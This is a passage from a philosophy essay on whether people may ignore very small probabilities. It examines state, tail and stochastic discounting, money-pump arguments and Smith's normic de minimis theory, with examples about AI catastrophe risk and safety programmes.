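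A company could be in Morris's position without a lottery. The earlier release has a 9-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which a company with Buffon's threshold ignores. If the company is unsure of its revenue and distinguishes 12,000 equally likely amounts, each successful outcome has a probability of about 8.3 in 100,000. A threshold low enough to count those outcomes would also count the catastrophe. A company with a fixed-price contract could therefore release a model that a company with uncertain sales could not. The second company could reply that all 12,000 amounts are "success", but then it is relying on a broad class of outcomes and no longer needs a lower threshold.

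### Catastrophe or no catastrophe

The simplest broad classes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". With those, the 10% risk is not divided, so the government buys its safety programme. The government can still treat some catastrophes as worse than others, because it uses the two classes only to decide what to ignore. Within any class it keeps, it can value the outcomes in as much detail as it likes.

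Nearly everyone would want this answer, but that is not a reason to choose those classes. Kosonen asks why we should divide states by whether an AI-driven catastrophe occurs, whatever form it takes and however much is at stake, rather than in some other way. Kosonen finds the choice arbitrary.

One possible defence appeals to duty. Barrington suggests that people with absolute duties should consider the total probability that an act violates a duty, rather than the probability of each state in which it would. Doris would then count a single risk of 0.4%, however many buildings there were. A government with a duty to protect its citizens from mass death could group catastrophes in the same way. But this defence works only if it is clear which outcomes violate the duty. For someone who just wants the best results, a disaster that kills 9.9 million people is nearly as bad as one that kills 10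 million, yet only the second is a catastrophe by Sotala's definition.

The government might also put scenarios in the same class if its decision affects them in the same way. Its programme halves the risk of every scenario, so which one would have happened makes no difference to that decision. This is a better reason than most for grouping them, because it depends on what the programme does and not on anyone's choice of words. But if each programme prevents only one scenario, each class contains only one scenario, and the government again refuses each of the 1,001 programmes on its own but buys them as a package.

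### Bundling far-fetched possibilities

If discounters may group possibilities into broad classes, they can also abuse that freedom. In a case that Kosonen takes from Balfour, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes one of the pub's ales is developing a vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. He adds that he has forgotten his wallet, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint.

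Suppose the pint has a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity. A discounter who treats "the stranger's disease destroys humanity" as a separate outcome ignores it because its probability is below Buffon's threshold. But extinction from this disease is no worse than extinction from AI on the same day, so there seems to be no reason to count them separately. AI alone puts the probability of "humanity goes extinct this century" far above the threshold. A discounter who counts this broader outcome must also count every reduction in its probability, including the pint's one in a trillion. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, which Kosonen cites as one of Greaves and MacAskill's more conservative estimates, the pint is worth 100 lives in expectation.

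This trick works for any event E, however improbable. One only has to find an event F that excludes E and has a probability of at least t, since

P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F) ≥ t

A hundred thousand mutually exclusive possibilities, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to 1 in 10,000, so absurd dangers can pass Buffon's threshold if enough of them are counted as one event. Someone who discounts small probabilities but can merge events without restriction never has to ignore anything, and so loses the protection from Pascal's muggers that made discounting attractive. A good rule therefore has to restrict how events are merged as well as how they are split.

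People can also merge possibilities without intending to cheat. Kosonen considers a person who thinks they have a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven. For that person, the probability of having at least 1,000 quadrillion happy days is above the threshold before any mugger appears, so they can't dismiss the mugger's offer by saying that such happiness is too improbable.

The natural reply is that Heaven has nothing to do with the mugger. The person should ask how likely it is that handing over the wallet makes the difference, just as Pascal should ask how likely it is that the pint does, and these are the probabilities used in state discounting.

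### Three ways to divide the states

A state discounter must also choose how finely to divide the possibilities. Kosonen again suggests dividing them by value, so that two possible situations belong to the same state if each option under comparison turns out equally well in both. The division therefore depends on which options one compares, and Kosonen distinguishes three versions. Pairwise state discounting compares two options at a time and divides the states anew for each pair. Set-dependent state discounting divides them once, using all the available options. Baseline state discounting compares each option separately with doing nothing.

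Kosonen tests the first two with a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 0.02. There are three options, and utility equals dollars:

| Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

Consider the pairs in turn:

- A against B: both options pay the same on 1 as on 2, so these numbers form one state with a probability of 0.02. That is exactly at the threshold, so the discounter keeps it. A is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = $20 and B is worth $10, so A is better.
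- B against C: C pays $1,000 only on 1, which is a state with a probability of 0.01. The discounter ignores it. On every other number B pays $10 and C pays $1, so B is better.
- C against A: C pays different amounts on 1 and 2, so they are now separate states with a probability of 0.01 each. The discounter ignores both. On the remaining numbers C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so C is better.

A pairwise discounter ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. This breaks acyclicity, the principle that a chain of preferences never leads back to its start. If all three options are available, the discounter has no best choice, because whichever they pick, another is better. Ordinary expected utility produces no circle, since A is worth $20, C $10.99 and B $10. The circle arises because A's 2% chance of winning counts as one possibility when A is compared with B, but as two smaller ones when A is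 compared with C.

Set-dependent discounting removes the circle of preferences when all three options are on offer, but not when someone faces them two at a time. With C available, 1 and 2 are separate states and the discounter ignores both. B pays the most on the other numbers, so the discounter chooses B. But if C is withdrawn, 1 and 2 become one state again and the discounter switches to A. This breaks contraction consistency, which requires a permissible option to remain permissible when other options are removed. It also breaks strong expansion consistency, which requires that if A is permissible in a smaller set that includes B, and B is permissible in a larger set, then A is permissible in the larger set too.

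This could lead the government to reject its safety programme. The programme has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, far above Buffon's threshold. The list of options could also include 501 gadgets, each costing as much as the programme and able to prevent the catastrophe in only one of 501 equally likely parts of that 5%. No gadget would be worth buying, even by ordinary expected utility. But their presence would divide the 5% into 501 states, each with a probability of about 1 in 10,020, just below the threshold. A set-dependent discounter would ignore all these states and reject the programme, so an opponent could block it just by proposing enough useless alternatives.

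Pairwise and set-dependent discounting also break stochastic dominance. This is the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Kosonen's example has two unusual coins that sometimes land on their edge, and a threshold of 0.03:

| | Heads: $10 | Edge: $100 | Tails: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
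| First coin | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Second coin | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Both coins give a 51% chance of at least $10, and the second is twice as likely to pay $100, so a bet on the second is better. But every state in which either coin lands on its edge has a probability below the threshold. Once the discounter ignores those states, the first coin has a 50.5% chance of paying $10 and the second only 50%. The discounter therefore values the first bet at $5.05 and the second at $5, and chooses the first.

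Baseline discounting scores each option independently of its rivals, so its preferences can't be circular, and useless gadgets don't affect it. But it violates an even more basic principle, statewise dominance, under which an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. Kosonen places nearly the same bets on a single random number from 1 to 100. The first option pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. The second is identical except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on 50. Compared with doing nothing, the first has a 1% state in which it pays $100, and the second has a 2% state. With a threshold of 0.03, the discounter ignores both states and again values the options at $5.05 and $5. The discounter therefore prefers the first, although the second pays $90 more on number 50 and the same on every other number.

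Kosonen mentions a possible patch, which is to remove every dominated option first and discount small probabilities only among the options that remain. This prevents the failures of dominance, though Kosonen thinks it looks ad hoc. The government's programme would still be rejected if catastrophes on different days differ in value. Each day on which the programme might prevent a catastrophe is then a separate state, and a 5% chance spread evenly over the 36,525 days of a century gives each state a probability of about 1.4 in a million. Under Buffon's threshold, all three versions ignore every one of those states and reject the programme. Removing dominated options first doesn't change this, because the programme is better than doing nothing if it prevents a catastrophe and slightly worse if it doesn't, so neither option dominates the other.

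## Does ignoring only the best and worst extremes solve the problem?

State discounting led to rejecting the safety programme because it compares each state's probability with the threshold, and one can always divide a state into less probable ones. Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas propose as a replacement for the common view, instead uses an outcome's place in the ranking from worst to best. It ignores only the two ends of the ranking, so an improbable outcome in the middle counts in full.

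### Trimming both ends

Kosonen gives an exact version of the procedure. To value a prospect:

1. Rank its possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove a total probability of t from the bottom of the ranking and the same amount from the top. If the cut falls inside an outcome, remove only part of that outcome's probability.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they again sum to 1.
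4. Calculate the expected utility.
5. If two prospects tie, choose the one with the higher ordinary expected utility.

If a catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen, the government with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 still buys the programme. The bottom cut reduces the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.0999. The top cut reduces the probability of a safe century by 0.0001, and rescaling gives the catastrophe a weight of 0.0999 ÷ 0.9998, or about 9.99%. Doing nothing is then worth −99.92 instead of −100, and the programme is worth −50.91 instead of −51.

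If the advisers divide the catastrophe into 1,001 equally bad scenarios, these all rank together at the bottom. The cut removes one of them and a sliver of another. If there are a million scenarios, it removes 1,000. In both cases, what remains has a total weight of 9.99%.

This holds in general. Let F(v) be the probability that a prospect X yields a utility of v or less, and let Q(q) be the utility at position q in the ranking, which is the lowest v for which F(v) is at least q. Q(0.5), for example, is the median. The value of X is the average of Q between the two cuts:

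Vₜ(X) = 1/(1 − 2t) × ∫ Q(q) dq, from q = t to q = 1 − t

Suppose an outcome with utility u and probability p is split into two pieces, each with utility u, whose probabilities p₁ and p₂ add up to p. For any level v, F(v) includes both pieces if u is at most v and neither if u is higher. F therefore stays the same at every level, and so do Q and Vₜ. Repeating the split extends this result to any finite number of pieces. Such splits also leave the tie-breaker, ordinary expected utility, unchanged, so the whole rule is partition-invariant for equally good pieces.

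Real pieces are seldom exactly equal in value. Small differences between them defeated individuation by preference, but they do little harm to tail discounting. If each piece's utility is within some distance d of the original outcome's, then Q changes by at most d at every position, and so does the average. A tail discounter can therefore treat extinction on Tuesday and extinction on Wednesday as different outcomes without thereby ignoring the risk of extinction. Beckstead and Thomas's prize of a random length of happy life, up to one year, is worth half a year.

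Large differences between the grouped outcomes can change the result. Suppose the 10% consists of a 9.995% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 0.005% chance of losing a million. The average loss is 1,499.5 units. A tail discounter who treats the catastrophe as a single outcome with that average loss values doing nothing at about −150. One who lists the two losses separately ignores the million-unit loss and gets about −100. Ordinary expected utility gives −149.95 either way. The tail discounter should use the more detailed list, because averaging the two losses includes an extreme that the rule was meant to exclude. Unlike a naive discounter, they can separate all outcomes that differ in value and still have some left to compare.

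In their slightly different version, Beckstead and Thomas call an outcome extreme if the probability of getting something at least as bad, or at least as good, is no higher than the threshold, and they ignore only whole outcomes. An undivided 10% catastrophe then keeps its full probability, and dividing it into slightly unequal parts can remove a total probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

Tail discounting also avoids the violations of dominance. With a threshold of 0.03, Kosonen's two coins that can land on their edge both have a trimmed value of about $5.11, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favour of the better one, by $6.90 to $6. In general, if one option stochastically dominates another, its Q is at least as high at every position, so its trimmed value can't be lower. The rule scores each option separately, so it produces no circular preferences. For the same reason, an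 opponent can't defeat the programme by proposing 501 useless gadgets.

### When the whole risk is below the threshold

A total risk of 10% is easy to keep. Suppose instead that the total risk of human extinction is 1 in 20,000, half of Buffon's threshold. If extinction is the worst possible result, a tail discounter cuts it away, as one would expect. But if something worse is likely enough, the cut falls on that instead:

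| Chance of a future worse than extinction | Share of the extinction risk that counts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 or less | none |
| 3 in 40,000 | half |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | all |

Kosonen argues that near-term extinction is probably not an extreme outcome. The suffering of people and animals may already outweigh the good in the world and may continue to, which would make a long future worse than extinction. The future may also go well and be better than extinction. Neither possibility is very improbable, so extinction ranks somewhere in the middle, and a tail discounter has to count it however small its probability is.

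Oddly, the table implies that if a government reduces the chance of the worse futures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which is surely an improvement, it would then ignore the extinction risk, although extinction is as likely as before.

Kosonen also records the more basic objection that people took up discounting to ignore tiny probabilities, and tail discounting often doesn't do this. Shivani's donation lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Even if that catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, its total probability of 0.1% is above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Tail discounting removes that 1 in 10,000 from the bottom whether or not she donates, so her whole reduction in risk falls in the part that remains and counts in full. The reward that Pascal's mugger promises also counts if Pascal thinks he may well go to Heaven, because the reward is then not extreme for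 him.

On the other hand, this feature partly solves the problem with divided choices. A tail discounter buys the first 1,000 of the 1,001 single-scenario programmes that the government refused earlier, since each costs 0.01 units and removes nearly 0.1 units of the expected loss that the discounter still counts. Only the last scenario falls below the threshold and is not prevented.

The asteroid crews also do better, if the downside of firing is small enough. Each shot has a 1-in-20,000 chance of success. A crew ignores its own shot if it expects at most one other crew to fire, because the Earth's total chance of survival would still be below 1 in 10,000, but it takes the shot into account if it expects two others to fire. Disaster follows only if nearly all the crews expect nearly all the others not to fire.

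But none of this comes from partition invariance, which concerns how one person describes the outcomes of one choice. It doesn't settle which risks belong in that choice. In the example of the 2,000 companies, each releases one AI model with a 9-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If a company includes the other releases in its calculation, the total probability of catastrophe is 16.5%, and the company counts its own share. If it considers only its own model, catastrophe is an extreme outcome with a probability below the threshold, so the company ignores it. The company that decides each morning whether to skip a safety check likewise has to decide whether to include the risks from the rest of the century. Both calculations are accurate, and tail discounting gives no reason to prefer either.

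### Capping the extremes

Kosonen describes a close relative, stochastic discounting, in which one caps the extreme utilities instead of removing them. List the possible positive utilities from lowest to highest, u₁ to uₙ. The value of the positive outcomes is

P(≥ u₁) · u₁ + P(≥ u₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + … + P(≥ uₘ) · (uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

where P(≥ u) is the probability of getting at least u, and uₘ is the highest level that a person has a probability of at least t of reaching. Carried on to uₙ, this sum would be ordinary expected utility, built up one step at a time. Stopping at uₘ has the same effect as treating every higher utility as if it were uₘ. One does the same for negative utilities, working downwards from zero, adds the two results, and again uses ordinary expected utility to break ties.

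Suppose a project has a 50% chance of gaining 10 units and a 1-in-20,000 chance of gaining a million. Its ordinary expected utility is 55. With Buffon's threshold, a stochastic discounter treats the million as another 10 and values the project at just over 5. In the running example, the chance of losing 1,000 units is far above the threshold, so the loss isn't capped and the catastrophe keeps its full 10%. Splitting the catastrophe into equally bad scenarios makes no difference, because the formula uses only the probability of reaching each level of utility.

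However, the formula's verdict depends on where zero is. In another of Kosonen's cases, the threshold is 0.02, and the choice is between a certain $1 and a gamble that has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. Someone with no money ignores the loss, values the gamble at $9.90 and takes it. Someone with $2,000 would still have $1,000 after losing, so their chance of ending up with at least $1,000 is 100%. No probability is below the threshold, so they count the loss in full and take the dollar. The richer person is more cautious only because their worst result is still above zero.

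History can have the same effect for someone who counts all the value in the world. Kosonen points out that if they learn the past was much better than they had thought, a small risk of a great loss may no longer take the total below zero, and they may have to stop ignoring it. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that events in distant times and places, which nobody can affect, should matter in this way.

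### Counting only the difference an act makes

Baseline versions of both rules leave out the rest of the world by comparing each option with doing nothing. For each state, one calculates how much better or worse the option would make things, ranks these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, and trims or caps the ends as before.

The government's programme has a 5% chance of making things 999 units better and a 95% chance of making them 1 unit worse. A tail discounter, who trims both ends of the ranking, values it at about 48.9 units, compared with 49 under ordinary expected utility. The date of the catastrophe, which caused trouble for state discounting, causes none here because the gains from preventing a catastrophe on different days are nearly equal. They therefore lie next to each other in the ranking, and the cut removes only a small part of them.

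Under the baseline versions, discounting also serves its original purpose again, because Pascal can refuse the mugger whatever his own chances of going to Heaven. But under these versions Shivani ignores her small chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each of the 2,000 companies ignores what it adds to the risk. The government again refuses all 1,001 small programmes one by one.

A discounter therefore has to choose between ranking final outcomes and ranking differences. If they rank final outcomes, small contributions to a large risk count, but so do many of the tiny probabilities they hoped to ignore. If they rank differences, they can ignore those probabilities, but they can again end up ignoring a large risk when it is divided among many people or days. Kosonen thinks baseline tail discounting still doesn't undermine longtermism, but that conclusion relies on pooling people's choices,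 which brings back the difficulties of deciding who belongs to the group.

### A cliff at the threshold

All these rules treat probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, tail discounting ranks a chance of improving 10⁸⁰ lives no higher than a chance of improving one life, if the first is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is slightly above it. They find the equivalent for harms even worse. Very close to the threshold, a chance of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year would be no worse than a very slightly greater chance of one person suffering for an hour.

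No threshold excludes exactly the long shots that people object to. Someone who ignores chances of 1 in 100,000 must still give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

### Paying to keep a bad gamble

Kosonen considers it a more serious problem that tail and stochastic discounting both violate Independence, one of the four consistency conditions behind the theorem that supports expected utility. Under Independence, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, as long as whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

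In the example, prospect A gives $0 for certain, prospect B is a coin toss between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000, and prospect C gives $1 for certain. Everyone should prefer A to B. Now suppose some event has a 2% chance of happening. If it happens, plan A gives the agent prospect A, and plan B gives them prospect B. If it doesn't, both plans give them prospect C.

| | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
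| Plan A | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Plan B | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

Suppose a tail discounter uses a threshold of 0.01. Trimming plan B removes the whole chance of losing $1,000,000, so the plan is worth $1. Trimming plan A leaves some chance of getting nothing, so it is worth 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about $0.99. The tail discounter therefore prefers plan B to plan A, even though they prefer A itself to B itself. A stochastic discounter with a threshold of 0.02 also prefers plan B, valuing it at $0.99 and plan A at $0.98. Both would prefer plan B however large the loss, even if it were a trillion dollars.

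A trader can exploit this with what philosophers call a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have had for nothing:

1. The agent starts with plan B. The trader offers to replace it with a copy that pays half a cent less whatever happens and allows no further trades.
2. If the agent refuses and the 2% event then happens, the trader will offer to exchange B for A free of charge.
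3. The agent knows that they would accept that exchange, since certainly getting nothing is better than a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000.
4. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing plan A, which is worth about $0.99. The copy of plan B is worth $0.995, so the agent pays the half cent.

The agent could have kept plan B for free by refusing both offers. Instead, they have paid to lose the chance of exchanging B for A, and are half a cent poorer in every possible state. If all the sums were a million times larger, they would have paid $5,000.

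A baseline discounter can avoid this mistake if the plan they already hold serves as the baseline. But Kosonen notes that they still make it if the trader offers plan B as something new.

An AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose a test has an 18-in-100,000 chance of finding a fault in a new model, and that releasing a faulty model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company plans to release the model whatever the test shows, its total risk is 9 in 100,000. A company that uses Buffon's threshold and has no other catastrophe to consider ignores this risk, so before the test it prefers releasing the model regardless to shelving it if it's faulty. If the test does find a fault, the risk of release becomes 50%, and the company will want to shelve the model. It would therefore pay something beforehand to make sure it couldn't act on the result.

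### Resolving on a plan

The usual reply is that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it. An agent that decides at the start to refuse both offers, and does so, loses nothing to the trader. Drivers who wanted to keep wearing seat belts until their last trip needed the same ability.

Keeping to the plan was sensible for the driver, but Kosonen objects to what it requires here. Once the 2% event has happened, the agent must keep a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000 in return for an equal chance of gaining $1, when they could walk away and lose nothing. The probability of the loss can even be close to 100%, as long as it was below the threshold at the start. A defender might answer that resolute people often have to do things that would look foolish out of context. Kosonen thinks this goes beyond what any plan can justify, and adds that an agent who can't keep resolutions would still lock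 in B beforehand if given a way to do so. Calling this irrational may simply assume that plan A is better, but that is hard to deny given the table.

Other policies do no better. A short-sighted agent, who takes whatever looks best at each step, avoids paying here by keeping plan B and later exchanging it for A. But Kosonen shows that a trader can exploit the same agent with a different series of offers, getting the agent to pay once to switch and again to switch back. A policy of avoiding any option that leads to a plan one would reject in a direct choice gives no guidance here, since accepting the first offer leads to an overpriced copy of plan B and refusing it leads to plan A.

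Fanatics have this problem too. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a fanatic who holds a version of the St. Petersburg game that gives one extra happy life whatever happens. Every possible result is finite, and the fanatic values a new game above any finite result, so once they see the result they will pay $100 to exchange it for a new game. Foreseeing this, they pay $50 now to rule out the exchange, when they could have kept the original game for nothing. This example is a fair answer to a critic who accepts fanaticism. But the trader can exploit the discounter with only a few ordinary sums of money, whereas exploiting the fanatic requires a game with an infinite expected value.

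### Rules without a threshold

Tail discounting gives the same verdict however the risk is divided because it uses only the probability of reaching each level of value. Other rules do this too, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets cautious people give extra weight to the worse part of a prospect. Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme case of Buchak's theory, in which the best and worst ends get almost no weight. The less extreme versions have no threshold, but they don't avoid fanaticism unless utility has an upper limit.

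In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a more permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable unless another stochastically dominates it. This seems far too weak, because it doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. It would also let the government refuse its safety programme, because doing nothing has a 90% chance of no loss at all, which the programme can't match.

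Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are very unsure how much value it contains apart from what they do. When this background uncertainty is added to both options, a loss of 1 unit hardly changes the chance of reaching any given total, while a 5% chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000 units changes it noticeably. If the background uncertainty is wide enough, and extreme totals don't become improbable too quickly, the option with the higher expected value dominates the other.

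The amount of background uncertainty needed can be quite small. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, one of Tarsney's examples, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. The programme dominates doing nothing once the background total lies, on average, about 19 units from its central value, a small distance next to a 1,000-unit catastrophe. The developer who can remove a 9-in-100,000 risk by giving up 0.01 units has to run the test once that average distance is about 111 units. This holds for each developer separately, so nobody has to decide whose releases to add together.

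The required uncertainty is roughly what an option gives up divided by the probability that it makes the difference. By donating to AI safety, Shivani would give up saving two lives for certain in exchange for a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving the future. If that future holds 100 trillion lives, the donation dominates the bed nets only when the average distance is at least about 20 billion lives. With less uncertainty than that, she may choose either. Tarsney sees this as a principled way to separate ordinary risks from Pascal's mugger without a threshold. But someone who counts all past lives, or animals, or possible life on other planets, could easily be that uncertain, and would then have to donate to AI safety. *Tiny probabilities of great value* also notes that stochastic dominance can sometimes require fanatical choices.

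Discounters can't avoid this by rejecting Tarsney's theory, because ordinary tail discounting also respects stochastic dominance. If they include the background in their calculations, they must choose the dominant option, however small the probability that it makes a difference. The baseline versions leave the background out, so they let a developer skip a test that stochastic dominance requires. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result in economics. Given plausible levels of background risk, no theory can respect stochastic dominance, take that risk into account and still allow people to be risk-averse about small gambles.

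## Can a risk be ignored for some reason other than its low probability?

The rules examined so far all use probabilities to decide what to ignore, although some, like tail discounting, also rank outcomes by value. Some philosophers have looked for a different reason to ignore a risk. Ideally, this reason would let anyone who may ignore two risks separately also ignore them together, which low probability does not guarantee.

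### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg used a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, to describe the difficulty. Suppose it is rational to accept any statement that is more than 99% probable. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is rational to accept that it will lose, and the same is true of each of the other 999 tickets. If one may also combine the statements one accepts, it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose, even though one is certain to win.

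The divided AI catastrophe has the same structure. It is like a lottery with 10,010 tickets, of which 1,001 each stand for a different catastrophic scenario and the rest for a safe century. The chance of drawing a catastrophic ticket is 10%, but each ticket has a probability of 1 in 10,010, just below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Someone who goes through the 1,001 tickets one at a time and accepts that none will be drawn has accepted that there will be no catastrophe.

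The mistake in both cases is to assume that if X and Y are each improbable, then "X or Y" is improbable too. This is also why the three demands on a discounter conflicted.

### Events that call for an explanation

Martin Smith, who raised the problem of the two kinds of asbestos, proposes that people may ignore a risk if it would be abnormal for the event to occur. By "abnormal" he means that the event would need a special explanation, not that it would be rare. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes longer, there must be some special explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. But if an opponent at poker beats three of a kind, that is bad luck and needs no special explanation.

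The distinction matters for two choices that probabilities can't explain. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, although they might kill someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery with one fatal ticket, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blanks, the lottery is less likely to kill than the drive, so any probability threshold that lets them ignore the risk of the drive also lets them ignore the risk of the lottery. On Smith's account they can treat the two risks differently, because a death on the road would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, whereas the fatal ticket could be drawn as easily as any other.

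To make this exact, Smith gives every possibility X a degree of abnormality, ab(X), which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. A higher degree means that X would need more explanation, given the evidence. The degrees obey three rules:

- ab(whatever is certain) = 0
- ab(whatever is impossible) = ∞
- ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

The reason for the last rule is that one can explain why "X or Y" happened by explaining whichever of the two needs less explanation. There is also a conditional degree, which measures how much explanation X would need on top of what Y already needs:

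ab(X given Y) = ab(X and Y) − ab(Y)

The person choosing sets a threshold, k, and may ignore any outcome whose degree of abnormality, given the act in question, is above k. They then rescale the ordinary probabilities of the remaining outcomes and maximise expected utility. Probability therefore affects only how much weight the remaining outcomes get. Smith calls this normic de minimis expected utility theory, and says only that people may ignore abnormal outcomes, not that they must.

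### Joining and splitting abnormal events

The degree of "X or Y" is the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y), so if both are above k, the degree of "X or Y" is too. Joining two ignorable risks therefore always produces an ignorable risk, so nobody can divide a risk that counts into parts that are all ignorable.

In the lottery, some ticket must come up, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or …" has degree 0. The smallest degree among the tickets is therefore 0, and if all the tickets are equally normal, each has degree 0. Nobody may then ignore any of the 1,001 catastrophic tickets, so the 10% counts in full.

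But the same argument applies to a fair coin. Every sequence of fifty tosses is as normal as every other, so fifty tails in a row has degree 0 and a person has to count it. Under the theory, Pascal can ignore his mugger, since real magic would need a lot of explanation, but the theory doesn't help with the coin game that led Bernoulli to neglect small probabilities.

Splitting the risk can still change a verdict. Suppose that the 10% risk of an AI catastrophe consists of a 4% risk with degree 1 and a 6% risk with degree 3, and that k is 2. As before, a catastrophe would lower utility by 1,000 units.

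| How the government describes the catastrophe | Degrees | What it ignores | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 1 | nothing | −100 |
| Two outcomes, of 4% and 6% | 1 and 3 | the 6% | −42.6 |
| The 4% in 401 equal parts, the 6% whole | 1 for each part, and 3 | the 6% | −42.6 |

In the first row, the whole catastrophe is as normal as its more normal part, the 4%, so all of it counts. In the second, the government separates the 6% and ignores it, and the 4% rescales to about 4.26%. In the third, the government divides the 4% into parts that each fall below Buffon's threshold, but the result stays the same because every part is as normal as the 4% was. The government buys its safety programme in all three rows.

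Smith proves that, in general, further detail makes no difference once a description is detailed enough that no outcome contains parts with different degrees. The theory is therefore not fully partition-invariant, but naive discounting has no level of detail beyond which its verdicts are sure to stop changing. Some outcome always has degree 0, so the calculation always has at least one outcome to include.

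### Likely events that are still abnormal

The rule that prevents splitting from hiding a risk also means that risks don't add up. In an example of Smith's, 20 supports hold up the roof of a building damaged by an earthquake, and the roof will collapse if any support fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so the failure of any one would be both improbable and abnormal. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 230 supports it would be about 90%. A collapse would still be as abnormal as the least abnormal support failure, so if a person may ignore each failure, they may also ignore the collapse.

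If all 1,001 AI scenarios have degree 3 and k is 2, the catastrophe has degree 3 too. The government may then ignore the whole 10% risk, even if its advisers don't divide it. A naive discounter who kept the catastrophe as one outcome would count it.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, shows the same weakness. An author has checked every statement in a long book and has good reason to believe each one, but knows from experience that the book almost certainly contains a mistake. A mistake in any particular statement would need explaining and so is abnormal. By the rule for "or", the existence of some mistake in the book is just as abnormal. Judging by abnormality gives a sensible answer about the lottery, but here it means the author can ignore a mistake that almost certainly exists.

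Smith leaves the case of the roof open. One could raise k until the collapse can no longer be ignored, but he admits that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason. He adds that probability thresholds are no better, because one can divide the collapse into outcomes that each fall below the threshold. For the same reason, he thinks it wouldn't help to require that an ignorable outcome be both abnormal and improbable.

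That last argument assumes that the probability test applies to each outcome separately. The test could instead limit the total probability of everything ignored. A person would ignore the most abnormal events first, then less and less abnormal ones, stopping before the total reached t. Under Buffon's threshold, they would then have to count the 18% risk of collapse, however anyone divided it. The order of abnormality would also determine which events to ignore, which Pruss found that a simple limit on the total did not do. Pascal could still ignore the mugger, as long as everything at least as abnormal as real magic had a total probability below t.

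### Paint, ticks and radon

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, who had earlier criticised the use of probability thresholds to decide which risks are negligible.

Their first objection concerns statewise dominance. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the buyer ignores that state, the paints look equally good, even though one is never better and sometimes much worse. Smith says one could accept this result, but he also suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected utility, so that the buyer chooses the safer paint. This fixes the problem with statewise dominance, because the theory ignores the same states for every option, but not the problem with stochastic dominance. If landing on edge is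 abnormal enough to ignore, Kosonen's two coins are again worth $5.05 and $5, so there is no tie to break and the person chooses the worse bet.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the theory lets people ignore dangers that are easy to deal with, such as diabetes and Addison's disease, which are abnormal conditions with effective treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If someone planning a trip has no symptoms and no known tick bite, having Lyme disease would take a lot of explaining, and it seems reasonable to ignore the possibility. They may have to take it seriously if they find a tick bite, which would leave less to explain if they had the disease, or develop a fever or rash, which would leave more to explain if they didn't.

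This is a good answer about diagnosis, but Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a harder case, in which a harm is abnormal yet quite likely. The roof is an example, and its difficulty does not come from missing evidence.

Their third objection is that the worst dangers may be the most abnormal. Building materials normally give off little radon, a radioactive gas, so a very high level would be more abnormal and more harmful than a slightly raised one. Smith denies that a low average makes a high level abnormal in his sense, because averages are statistical evidence, like the number of tickets in a lottery. But if inspectors had tested the materials and found nothing, a high level would need explaining.

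Smith also rejects the principle that one should never ignore extreme dangers. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two grocery shops, and the road to one passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking peace talks and starting a nuclear war. The harm is so great that even a minute difference in probability could outweigh the difference in the shops' prices. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore the extra risk, and most shoppers would agree.

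### Would an AI catastrophe be abnormal?

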